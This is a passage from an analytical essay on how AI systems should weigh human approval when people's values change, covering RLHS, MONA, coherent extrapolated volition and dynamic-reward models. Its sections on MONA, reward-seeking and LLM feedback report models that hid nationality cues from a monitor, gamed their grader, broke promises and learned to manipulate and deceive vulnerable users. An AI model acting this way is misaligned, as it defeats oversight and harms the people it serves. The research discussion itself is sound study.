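Liang and colleagues propose a remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which raters see the simulated outcome of advice before they score it. A simulated shopper takes the chatbot's advice and buys something, a language model works out whether the purchase met her needs, and the rater then scores the advice. The simulation may contain errors, but the chatbot can't exploit them by exaggerating, because the simulation doesn't rely on the chatbot's description of the television.

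In a test with 200 people, those who used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings gave it 3.74 out of 5 at first, but only 2.65 once they learned whether their purchase met their requirements. The chatbot trained with hindsight scored 3.69 at first and 3.71 afterward. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

This is good evidence about shopping advice, but the researchers gave each participant a requirement, such as 8K resolution, that stayed the same after the purchase. The theory behind RLHS similarly assumes that a person's preferences stay the same for the whole period. It defines her utility as *U*(τ; θ), where τ is what happens to her and what she does, and θ is her preferences. Ruth, who has the job offer abroad, would need two values of θ, because going is worth 3 by her present preferences and 9 by the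 ones she would acquire. Even a perfect simulation of her life abroad wouldn't show which to use.

The designers of the council's system would therefore have to choose between two options. They could show today's ministers a simulation of ten years in the towns, including interviews in which their later selves say how glad they are. The ministers would know far more than before, but they would still be judging the towns from outside and by their present values, and they might not know what to make of the interviews. The system could instead simulate the later ministers and have them do the rating. Eight of the nine would then approve, but that would leave the interpretation question open.

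Both versions also need an accurate simulation of a country that has never existed. Keeping the simulation independent of the system's proposal stops the system from exploiting errors, but it doesn't provide the missing data about such a country.

### Approving each step in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach in *MONA*, where a system's score does not depend on how its actions turn out. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers would not want. If the score depends on outcomes, a system can learn a long plan that produces good-looking results by means nobody understands.

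Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action with the highest total of immediate and expected later rewards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval, which is her estimate of how useful the action will be in the future. The system maximises *r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ, where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the approval. The overseer can think as far ahead as she likes, but she must not base her approval on what the action actually led to.

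In one experiment, a language model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality by describing the same finances more favourably for some applicants than for others, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed it. With MONA, the model did not learn to do this, and its decisions were about as good as they could be without using nationality. But when the researchers based the approval on results, by scoring the loan decisions of a separate, frozen model, the model learned to hint at nationality again.

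Farquhar and colleagues conclude that foresight is safer than hindsight for training very capable systems. But MONA and RLHS guard against different failures. MONA does not stop a system from making a single step sound better than it is, which is the problem RLHS addresses. Hindsight works well when raters can recognise a bad outcome, as shoppers can. Whether the ministers would recognise the towns as a bad outcome depends on what they had come to value by then.

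Under MONA, today's ministers would judge the whole plan in advance, and seven would refuse. The system might instead propose it piece by piece, with an income for every household this year and a few towns the next. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and the ministers could probably evaluate a single nursery. But thousands of such steps would change how the country lives. If an early step made the ministers easier to please later, MONA would not reward the system for that effect. They might become easier to please anyway, and by the time the last town was approved, the council's values might have changed since it approved the first.

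The ministers could also get help with forecasting. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer might use a prediction market, where traders bet on what will happen. They warn that traders in the loan example might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high score without mentioning the problem. A market on whether the ministers will be glad in ten years would have the same weakness. Traders who expected the towns to wear down the ministers' ambitions would bet on approval, and the ministers could not tell from the price that this was the reason.

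### The verdict after long thought

In 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an approval-directed agent. It estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if she considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the basic version, the system predicts what she would say now if she had more time to think. She does not actually do this thinking or live with the result first.

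How long the overseer should have to think is hard to decide. Christiano worried that thinking for a very long time might change her priorities, and preferred something like the answer she would give after a few hours at her desk. A minister's values would hardly change in a few hours, but she could not find out in that time what ten years in a town is like. With a simulated century to think, she might work out much more, but she might also come to care about different things. If Paul is right, no amount of thinking would tell her what life in the towns would be worth to her. But if Bykvist is right that people mostly need to know things like how happy and healthy they would be, a few weeks with good advisers might tell her most of what she needs to know.

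Defenders can reply that the system doesn't have to assume the overseer would be certain, because it can predict her uncertainty too. In Christiano's example, the system estimates a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse. If the overseer knows whether it will collapse, and always rates the best option 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the system drives across. To prevent this, her ratings must also reflect how bad a collapse would be.

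The same method could make the council's system cautious. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that the ministers, after long thought, would rate the plan at 1, and a 40% chance that they would rate it at 0. The plan's expected rating is 0.6. They might rate building a single town first at 0.8 in either case, because it would be useful if the plan is good and would do little harm if it isn't. That rating is higher, so the system would build the single town first.

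This is a strong reply because the system needs no special rule to be careful. But it does need an accurate estimate of how unsure the ministers would be. If it wrongly put the chance of their approving at 90%, it would go ahead with the whole plan. This mistake is realistic, since the language models in Ghenis's tests were badly overconfident about changes in public opinion.

Another reply is that most actions are not transformative. A post on the site Arbital groups approval-directed agents with other systems that serve people's short-term, practical preferences, and argues that such systems are robust to certain kinds of error. Even a system that understands people only very vaguely could work out that they don't want it to kill them. Most of what a government's system does each day, such as scheduling road repairs or paying pensions, doesn't change people's core values. The overseer will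 then usually judge an action by the same values now and later, so it matters much less which judgment the system forecasts.

This seems right, and it is probably the best general defence of acting on approval forecasts, but the system still has to recognise the exceptions. Moving most of a country out of its cities is an obvious one, but a new way of grouping children in schools might also unexpectedly change what a generation cares about.

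### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a design that idealises people as well as giving them more time to think. In its first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. His "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's volition, meaning what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI should act only where these wishes agree.

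The example works because learning where the diamond is doesn't change what Fred wants. But a minister who learned what life in the towns was like by living there might come to prefer it, so it is unclear whether a forecast of what she would want "if she knew more" should use her old values or her new ones.

Yudkowsky partly anticipates this. He uses "spread" for how unpredictable an extrapolated wish is, and "muddle" for how much it contradicts itself, as when someone wants a banana only until he gets one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the present person. When there is too much spread and muddle, he thinks a young AI should stop or call a programmer rather than guess. He also thinks the design should make it easier for people's extrapolated selves to veto something than to push present people into one particular future.

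The towns are a very specific future, and seven ministers reject them today, so the plan would probably fail these tests. But Yudkowsky relies a good deal on predicting what people would regret. Ministers who would be glad of the towns if they moved and of the cities if they stayed would regret neither choice. They would not be muddled either, since none of them would contradict herself. The disagreement would appear as spread only if the system considered both paths. If it extrapolated only from a future in which people had already moved, it might find strong agreement in favour of the towns.

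Yudkowsky's simpler rule for people who want to help a friend is that they should not act on a guess about the friend's volition that the friend would not readily accept. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should not go ahead. Under this rule, the ministers' seven refusals would also be enough to stop the plan, if the ministers had heard the case for it. Yudkowsky does not apply the rule to AI, partly because he thinks people are unusually bad at extrapolating for others and too fond of interfering in their lives.

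### Whether an ideal adviser could compare lives

Philosophers had already met this difficulty in full-information theories of well-being. In Peter Railton's theory, a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of herself, acting as her adviser, would want her actual self to want. Sobel and Rosati objected that no such adviser is possible. As Shemmer (2011) explains in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, the adviser would have to know how each life feels to the person living it. She can't experience the towns as both a contented resident and an ambitious lawyer at once, because each point of view excludes the other.

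She might try the lives one after another. But if she remembered thirty happy years in a town, she would experience the lawyer's life differently from a lawyer who had never left the city. Wiping her memory between lives would prevent this, but she could not compare the lives unless the memories came back. If they all came back together, she would have several verdicts, each based on different values, and no obvious way to choose between them.

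Norlin reports that Rosati contrasts choosing a way of life with choosing an ice cream. A person would end up with the same tastes whether she tried liquorice or peach. But someone choosing between a life of close attention to others and a life of deliberate insensitivity is choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

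Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that the objection does not affect theories based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was *capable* of knowing. Shemmer thinks Sobel and Rosati's argument succeeds against Railton's view as usually stated.

Shemmer also describes a man whose fully informed self converts to a religion, which the evidence allows but does not require, and wants him to convert too. It may still be unreasonable for the man to follow this advice. It could likewise be unreasonable for today's ministers to follow an adviser who had come to love the towns. Shemmer suggests that, at a minimum, someone the advised person has good reason to trust should be able to see why the advice makes sense for her. This is a useful test for an AI system, because the system could not pass it just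 by saying "you would love it if you had lived it".

Defenders of coherent extrapolated volition have several answers. The most modest is that the system only estimates what people would want, so it doesn't need a perfect adviser. Another is that a computer could model how a person would respond to each life without living any of them. This avoids the problem of memory, but the model would still predict different responses from the minister who had moved and the minister who had stayed.

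A third answer is to keep all the conflicting versions of a person and let them bargain or vote. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes a similar scheme for humanity, in which delegates representing billions of people would negotiate and vote on what the AI does. Such a parliament removes the need for one adviser who has lived every life, but somebody has to decide who sits in it. Suppose a minister has 100 delegates, and those who lived in the towns would all vote for the plan while the rest would all vote against it. The plan passes if the first group has 60 seats and fails if it has 40. The forecast can't supply that number, and choosing it is much like choosing the weight Ruth gives to her present self.

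### Models that side with their grader

Each of these designs treats approval as a sign of what people want, but training may instead produce a system that pursues the approval itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI asked for a random odd number. The model answered 4 after a stray block of data in the request indicated that the grader, the process that scores a model's answers, rewarded even numbers.

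To measure this tendency, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewarded one coding style, and users or developers who preferred another. The second copy's documents swapped the two styles. The researchers then compared how often the two copies used the first style. If the first copy used it 70% of the time and the second 30%, the "grader gap" would be 40 points. A model that always used the style preferred by users or developers would have a negative gap.

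Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents set other authorities against each other, the gaps stayed small and changed less, so the model had not just become more obedient to everyone. Its honesty also came to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task, and the late version's willingness to break the promise depended much more on that belief than the early version's.

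The method also worked fairly well on models whose tendencies the researchers knew something about. Redwood Research had trained an open model to reward hack, and its average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second model with similar training changed far less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned to reward hack less thoroughly.

The training run was meant to improve o3's abilities, not to win people's approval, and the versions tested were not finished products, so the study is indirect evidence about a system like the council's. But it shows that training can strengthen a model's tendency to do what its grader rewards over what the people it is supposed to serve want. This tendency would be hard to notice from the model's behaviour when the grader rewards what those people want.

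The council's system would usually behave much the same whether it was trying to serve the ministers or only to get a high approval score. But suppose it could build one of two kinds of town. The first would give the ministers the time and company they had always wanted, and eight of the nine would approve. The second would gradually weaken their ambitions, and all nine would approve. A system that pursued only the score would build the second kind.

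## When the system's action changes the person who approves

The council's system could raise its score by building towns that weaken the ministers' ambitions, because those towns would change the people who give the score. Carroll and colleagues built a general model of this situation and used it to compare eight rules an AI system might follow. Every rule either rewards the system for changing people in ways they may not want or is so restrictive that the system can often do nothing.

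### A model in which values change

The model extends a standard tool in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states the world can be in (*S*), a set of actions the system can take (*A*), a transition function (*T*) that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function (*R*) that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon (*H*).

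A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) adds the person to the model. It has five parts, ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*θ⟩. The new part, Θ, is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. Each state, θ, includes whatever affects her ratings, including her values, beliefs and moods. The transition function, *T*, now gives the probability of her next cognitive state as well as the world's next state, so the system's actions can change both. Each cognitive state also has its own reward function, *R*θ. Ruth's ratings fit this pattern, since emigrating scores 3 in one cognitive state and 9 in another.

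The scores in *R*θ are what the best available method of learning a person's ratings would report if she were in state θ. Present methods can't cleanly separate values from tiredness or false beliefs, so the model covers many changes much shallower than a personal transformation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises the more basic question of whether preferences adequately represent human values. The model does not depend entirely on the answer, because *R*θ could also stand for a person's well-being or her considered values, and these can change too.

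A policy is optimal by a given θ if it has the highest expected total score when we use that θ to score every step. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal by every reachable θ. A θ is reachable if at least one policy has some chance of producing it. Changing values do not always cause ambiguity. If a woman prefers the coast road to the motorway, and will prefer it even more after a year by the sea, she would choose the coast road both before and after that year.

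When a step changes a person's values from θ to θ′, the designers have to decide whether to score that step by θ, θ′ or some other θ. It may seem simpler to use a single reward function that treats the person's values as one more fact about the world, but Carroll and colleagues argue that this only hides the choice.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state.

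| | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original values | +10 | −100 |
| Bob's values as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

The system should never show him the theories if judged by his original values, but should always show them if judged by his new ones. The case is normatively ambiguous because no policy is optimal under both sets of values.

Suppose the system maximises Bob's total approval, with each step scored by the values he has at that step. Bob scores the first conspiracy theory at −100 under his original values and each later one at +100 under his new values. Over *H* steps, the total is −100 + 100(*H* − 1), or 100*H* − 200, compared with 10*H* for doing nothing. Over two steps, converting him scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three, converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30, so the system will convert him whenever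 the horizon is longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems that learn from clicks over a long horizon work roughly this way, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Someone could object that if Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, the original Bob should score the first step much lower than −100. He would have to score it at −8,900 or below to keep the system from converting him over 100 steps. But the converted Bob could then raise his scores to make conversion worthwhile again, and the original Bob would have to lower his further. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting, where people misreport how much they care in order to get the result they want.

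Maximising the approval a person gives at each step can even lead to a policy that all of her selves oppose. In another of the paper's examples, under a person's original values, doing nothing scores 5 per step and influencing her scores 0. Under the new values she has after being influenced, doing nothing scores 25 and influencing her scores 20. Both sets of values therefore favour doing nothing by 5 points at every step. But over ten steps, doing nothing throughout scores 50, while influencing her for nine steps and stopping at the last scores 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185.

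She gives everything a higher rating with her new values. A defender of the rule can take this as evidence that she is better off only by assuming, as with Ruth's ratings, that both selves use the same scale. If she has merely started rating more generously, the system has gained 135 points without doing her any good.

### The same numbers with a different story

Most people would say the system shouldn't convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues tell a second story with the same numbers. Diana is on the couch, tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she doesn't want the nudge. Once she has exercised and has more energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her, even on days when she will be too tired to want it.

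Many people would say the trainer should nudge Diana, though others would think she has a right to be left alone. If the system should nudge Diana but not convert Bob, no rule that uses only the numbers can be right about both, because their numbers are identical. This is a mathematical version of the interpretation question, since the ratings record that a person approves afterwards, but not whether exercise gave them back the energy to do what they cared about or a stream of misinformation changed what they cared about.

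One reply is that the model should include whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept that a complete enough model might do so, but they doubt that people's ratings could supply all the relevant information. This seems right, since Bob, once converted, would probably say that the theories had opened his eyes.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds that people's moral preferences are unstable over time, and argues that an AI system should choose between earlier and later preferences based on why they changed. The later answer is the better guide if people changed it because they had thought the question through, but it may not be if they had simply stopped paying attention to some of the information.

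### Derek the poet

The designers could try to avoid Bob's problem by scoring every step by a person's original values. Making him easier to please would then not raise the system's score. But the system may still change people, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't doing anything about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he does become a poet, he will hate the life.

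A system that scores everything by Derek's original values will push him into poetry and keep him there. As a poet, he would rate each step at −10. Suppose, for illustration, that his original values rate each step as a poet at +10. Twenty steps would then total 200 by his original values and −200 by his values as a poet. The change in Derek's values is a side effect of the life his original values favor, not a goal of the system. Because the system's scoring leaves out his ratings as a poet, its plan would stay the same even if he rated each step at −1,000.

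Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and some people would thank an assistant for holding them to an ambition like that. But keeping him at it for decades after he has stopped wanting it is harder to defend.

Optimizing for a person's original values can also lock them in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his values, the best policy by those values is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to convert him again if he drifts back to his old self. Asking him for new ratings every so often wouldn't necessarily help, because as long as the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same.

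*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models lock-in across a whole population. Each person has a personal AI assistant that keeps a running average of her past values. At each step, her values move towards that average, her neighbours' values and the values that best suit current conditions, with some random variation.

A simplified case with made-up numbers, which leaves out the neighbours and the random variation, shows how lock-in happens. Conditions change so that the best-suited value moves from 0, where the user starts, to 1. Without an assistant, she closes 10% of the remaining gap at each step and eventually gets very close to 1. With an assistant whose model of her stays fixed at 0, she is also pulled 40% of the way back towards that model at each step. She gets stuck at 0.2, where the pull forward (0.1 × 0.8) equals the pull back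 (0.4 × 0.2). If the assistant keeps updating its model, she still approaches 1, but more slowly.

Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as their users change. They also suggest that holding someone to her current values may prevent the transformative experiences through which values often change. But in their model, a user is better off the more closely her values (or her assistant's picture of them) match the ones that suit her conditions. This assumes that the values that suit her conditions are better. By that measure, Bob's conversion would be progress if he lived somewhere that rewarded conspiracy theorists. They say that they are not making ethical prescriptions, so their results are better evidence that lock-in can happen than that it is bad in a particular case.

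### Longer and shorter horizons

Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if it changes how likely her values are to develop in various ways, compared with a policy of always doing nothing. A rule creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy optimal under the rule influences her. Under this definition, the system doesn't have to aim at the change, so Derek's case counts.

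One theorem about rules that maximise approval as it comes covers cases with a finite number of states and actions, two possible sets of values, no chance events, and a change of values that can't be undone. If some policy would earn a higher average score per step after changing the person than the best long-run average the system could get without changing her, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy will change her.

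The reason is that the change has a fixed cost, while the gain from it grows with every step. In Bob's case, converting him beats doing nothing by 90*H* − 200. The 200 is paid once and the 90 comes in at every step, so conversion pays from the third step on. (The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Bob, because he goes back to normal if the system stops, but the arithmetic works in the same way.)

The theorem's condition is easy to meet. It requires only that the person could become someone who would, in the long run, give higher ratings than their present self would, and this is probably true of most people.

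Giving the system a short horizon can prevent some manipulation, but it can also hide the damage that influence does. A system that plans over five steps can't learn to carry out a manipulation that takes ten, and it may not have time to make up for the reward it loses by attempting a shorter one. But clickbait gets a user to click now and leaves her disillusioned with the recommendations later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it even though it loses clicks in the end. A longer horizon takes those lost clicks into account, and YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

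A longer horizon could let the system discover something worse, such as how to make the user addicted. There isn't a safe length in between, either. Carroll and colleagues construct one case in which influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and another in which it is optimal exactly when the number of steps is odd. The second case shouldn't be expected in practice, but the first could easily happen when influence takes some effort to set up and its benefits wear off.

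It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, but it chose the one it predicted would lead to the longest viewing session. That prediction depends on what the user and the recommender do after the current video. If developers keep retraining such a system on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will end up with the same policy as a system that plans over the whole session. The training method MONA would prevent this, because its overseer must not base her approval on what an action led to.

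In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) tested whether language models learn to influence people. They trained the models on feedback from simulated users, like the thumbs-up that real users give a chatbot, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them and behaved properly with everyone else, so a developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily have missed the problem. The users were simulated, and manipulating someone into giving a thumbs-up is a smaller thing than changing what they care about. But the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce manipulative strategies that nobody designed.

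### Eight rules compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, which they call objectives. The table shows which values each rule uses and what it would do to Bob and Derek if they started with their original values and the system had plenty of steps.

| Objective | Values that score each step | Bob | Derek | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Converted | Left alone | Rewards turning people into ones who give higher ratings |
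| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Converted | Pushed into poetry until the last step | Ignores what every earlier self wanted |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Left alone | Pushed into poetry | Locks in old values, or makes the later self miserable for their sake |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Left alone | Pushed into poetry | Can't help people improve on how they would have changed anyway |
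| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at that step, but the system must not alter how they develop | Left alone | Left alone | Forbids good influence too, and often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those the person has now, for the next step only | Left alone | Pushed into poetry | Misses later costs and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Somebody has to know which set is correct |
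| ParetoUD | Every reachable set, each with a veto | Left alone | Left alone | Often allows only inaction |

The final-reward rule gives the system the most freedom to manipulate. Under this rule, the system would convert Bob even with a horizon of one step, because a converted Bob scores the conversion at +100, while an unconverted Bob scores being left alone at only +10. It would encourage Derek to write until the last step and then let him stop, because once he stops he admires poets again and would approve of the years he spent writing.

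Carroll and colleagues also place existing methods in the table, but only loosely, because the designers of those methods mostly assumed that values stay the same. They think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, and myopic reward if the whole reply does. On the final-reward reading, the training creates an incentive to flatter the raters, since they judge the reply after it has influenced them. Coherent extrapolated volition is a form of privileged reward that treats an idealised person's values as the correct ones.

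Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both men alone. They would also leave Diana on the couch.

### Beating inaction by every set of values

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight rules. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" (the UD in the name) if, by every reachable set of values, its expected total score is at least as high as that of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system then rules out any for which another policy scores higher by one set of values and no lower by any other.

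The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career Taylor took up, but the cook, the teacher and the undecided Taylor all rank staying stuck last, so encouraging either career satisfies the rule. The rule also avoids putting different selves' ratings on one scale, because it compares each self's ratings only with that self's other ratings.

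Cases like Taylor's are probably unusual. Converting Bob over *H* steps fails because it scores −100*H* by his original values, while doing nothing scores 10*H*. The plan to move the country into small towns would also fail, because seven ministers reject it by their present values. Doing nothing always passes because it ties with itself, and it is the only option that passes when a person's possible selves disagree enough.

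An action can also fail the test because of values that nobody holds or ever will. The test counts a set of values as reachable if any policy could produce it, even a policy of brainwashing that the system would never carry out. Suppose the system could make a minister loathe public libraries. By those values, opening a library is worse than doing nothing, so the test forbids it. The designers could exclude such values, but they would then have to decide which changes of values are legitimate, a decision the test was meant to spare them.

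Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the DR-MDP and argue that the test makes alignment trivial because it would so often recommend inaction. They think AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want, so designers should limit how a system may do it. The system would pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within those limits. One limit caps how much conflict the system may cause between her short-term wants, goals, identity and deeper values. Another requires that she not be too dissatisfied when she looks back and judges the whole course of events by the values she ends up with.

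The requirement about looking back would protect Derek, who would hate his life as a poet, but not Bob, who would be delighted with his. It would also allow the towns if eight of the nine ministers were glad of them. To prevent these outcomes, Kanwal and Tran would have to rely on other limits, since they also want to keep people's beliefs accurate and guard against manipulation. Those limits would have to distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Their model has an advantage here because it represents a person's beliefs separately from her preferences, so it could record that Bob's new preferences rest on false beliefs.

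Any comparison with inaction also requires a clear definition of inaction. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult and say designers should be especially cautious where they can't define it. A recommender system, for instance, has to recommend something. In their clickbait example, they count showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

The choice of default can decide the result. In Ruth's case, the test forbids whichever option is not the default. If she stays at home by default, a system that proposes sending her abroad fails the test, because by her present values going is worth 3 and staying is worth 6. If her employer posts her abroad by default, a system that proposes keeping her at home also fails, because by the values she would acquire abroad, going is worth 9 and staying is worth 2. For the council, doing nothing might mean running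 the country as it is now, in which case the plan fails. It might also mean switching off the system that runs the hospitals and pays the pensions, and almost any plan would be better than that.

Carroll and colleagues mention other limits. Their examples are very simple, though a simple example is enough to show that a rule can fail. The model can't directly record what a person thinks of a change in her values, only what she thinks of the actions that cause it. Derek can rate being a poet, but he can't separately say that he would hate to become a man who despises poetry. They also point out that companies have commercial reasons to influence people, so they might not use even a perfect rule.

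### Values that are not on the list

All of these results assume that the system has complete information about the sets of values a person could come to have, how each set would score every step, and how likely each action is to lead to it. Carroll and colleagues argue that this makes their conclusion stronger. In Bob's case, the system can predict his later judgment perfectly but still has no neutral way to decide whether that judgment should count, so better forecasting would not help.

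In practice, the system would have to learn all this from data. Carroll and colleagues sketch a method in which researchers find people in each cognitive state, learn how those people rate things, and use the histories of many people to learn how one state leads to another. This requires somebody to be in every relevant state already, and people to change in much the same way. The method might work for conspiracy theorists, but it wouldn't work for the towns, because nobody has yet acquired the values that ten years there would produce.

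If some possible values are missing from the list, each rule gets harder to use. Real-time and final reward need ratings from people who don't exist yet. The system would have to guess those ratings, and it would tend to favour plans where its guesses are too optimistic, because it looks for the plan with the highest score. Initial reward can still use the ministers' present values, but the system would have no information about how miserable it was making the people they became.

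A different problem for ParetoUD is that the system may not foresee every set of values the ministers could acquire. Suppose it has listed three sets they might acquire in a single trial town, and the town is better than doing nothing by all three and by their present values. They might still acquire a fourth set, by which the town is worse. If the system ignores this possibility, passing the test no longer guarantees that no future self would object. If it allows for unlisted values that could rule out an option, only doing nothing is sure to pass.

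The woman deciding about parenthood could add one entry for everything she hadn't thought of, because an unlikely surprise has little effect on an average. Such an entry doesn't work for a test that every set of values has to pass, because a single unknown objection is enough to fail it, however unlikely that objection is.

The system might also make its forecasts more reliable by changing the people it forecasts. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents may acquire hidden incentives to move users' preferences into more predictable states. If the council's system did better when its forecasts came true, it would have an incentive to favor towns where everyone lived alike and wanted the same few things, because it could predict the ministers' approval quite accurately.

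## What a system could do when approval cannot be forecast

### Asking instead of predicting

The council's system could stop forecasting and ask the nine ministers what they want. Their answers would add little to what it knows about their later judgment, because they would be guessing too, perhaps less accurately than the system. If they gave their present view, the system would get the seven refusals it already expects.

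Asking still does some things that predicting can't. The ministers might raise an objection the system has not thought of, or have changed their minds since it last collected data about them. Their answer also gives or withholds permission, which no prediction can do, however accurate. A bank that could predict with 99% accuracy which customers would accept a loan still couldn't pay in the money and start charging interest without asking them.

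It is less clear whether people can give permission for something they can't imagine. Psychiatrists have begun to use psychedelic drugs in therapy, and *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* (Villiger, 2024) asks whether patients can give informed consent to a treatment that may transform them. In *Informed Consent Under Ignorance* (2024), Villiger finds it unconvincing that this kind of ignorance prevents informed consent, but argues that doctors and patients should discuss it openly. By that standard, the ministers could validly agree to the plan if the system told them plainly that nobody knows how they will judge it. But unlike a patient, the ministers would be deciding for a whole country.

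The wording of the question can affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people liked a medical treatment better when researchers described its results as a survival rate instead of the equivalent mortality rate. A system scored on the ministers' approval could learn to use whichever description was most likely to win it, so someone other than the system should write the question.

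Kanwal and Tran suggest that safeguards should increase with a system's influence on people, so the system could ask only about plans that would affect people greatly, like the towns.

### Small steps and gradual drift

The system could build one town, let people live there for a year, and ask the council again before building the next, much as Ullmann-Margalit advised people to ease into big decisions. Sebo and Paul, in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, see a difficulty with such trials. Their example is someone who wants to do as much good as possible and could try a summer internship in finance before choosing a career there to give the money away. But an informative internship may already be changing her preferences, and she may not learn much about the career from one that doesn't.

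This dilemma seems overstated, because a trial can reveal some things and not others. A week in a trial town would reveal cramped kitchens and a bad bus service without changing what anybody cared about. It wouldn't show how five years without a career would affect an ambitious person, and a trial long enough to show that would probably change the residents' values. The council could demolish the town afterwards, but it couldn't restore the residents' original values.

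A system that asks permission at every step can end up a long way from where it started. Suppose the ways of life a country could adopt lie on a line, with the present one at 0 and the system's full plan at 10. An overseer whose values also start at 0 accepts any way of life within one unit of her values. She would reject the full plan if the system proposed it today. But she accepts a move to 1, and after she has lived with it for a while, her values shift to 1 as well. She then accepts a move to 2, and after ten such steps she has approved 10.

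The drift is slower if her values don't catch up completely. Suppose each proposal is one unit beyond her current values, and living with the result moves her values by *a* units. The tenth proposal is then 1 + 9*a* units from her original values, which is 10 if *a* is 1, 3.7 if *a* is 0.3, and only 1 if *a* is 0. So asking again after each step works well if the steps don't change her values, and less well the more they do.

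Who chooses the direction also matters. A system that always proposes steps towards the same plan moves her ten units in ten steps. If each step were equally likely to go either way, she would typically end up only about three units from where she started.

Ending up at 10 isn't necessarily bad. Many people hold views at forty that they would have rejected at twenty, and some came to those views gradually and for good reasons. But the overseer's ten sincere approvals don't show that the plan served her original values, because she gave most of those approvals after her values had changed.

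Kanwal and Tran would limit the total change as well as each step. They compare the values a person would be expected to have under the system's policy with those she would have under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. If Δ(*t*) is the distance between the two at time *t*, their rules are:

- Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ* at every step
- Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*

They describe the first rule as a limit on the speed of change, but it is stricter, because Δ(*t*) measures the distance from the baseline, not from the previous step. If the overseer would otherwise have stayed at 0 and *δ* is 1, she can never reach 2. The second rule adds up the distances over time. Ten steps of one unit each add up to 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55, and a budget of 20 would rule out the sixth step. But a permanent change of one unit would also use up that budget in twenty steps. The rule treats a small, lasting change like a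 large, brief one, although people might care much more about one than the other.

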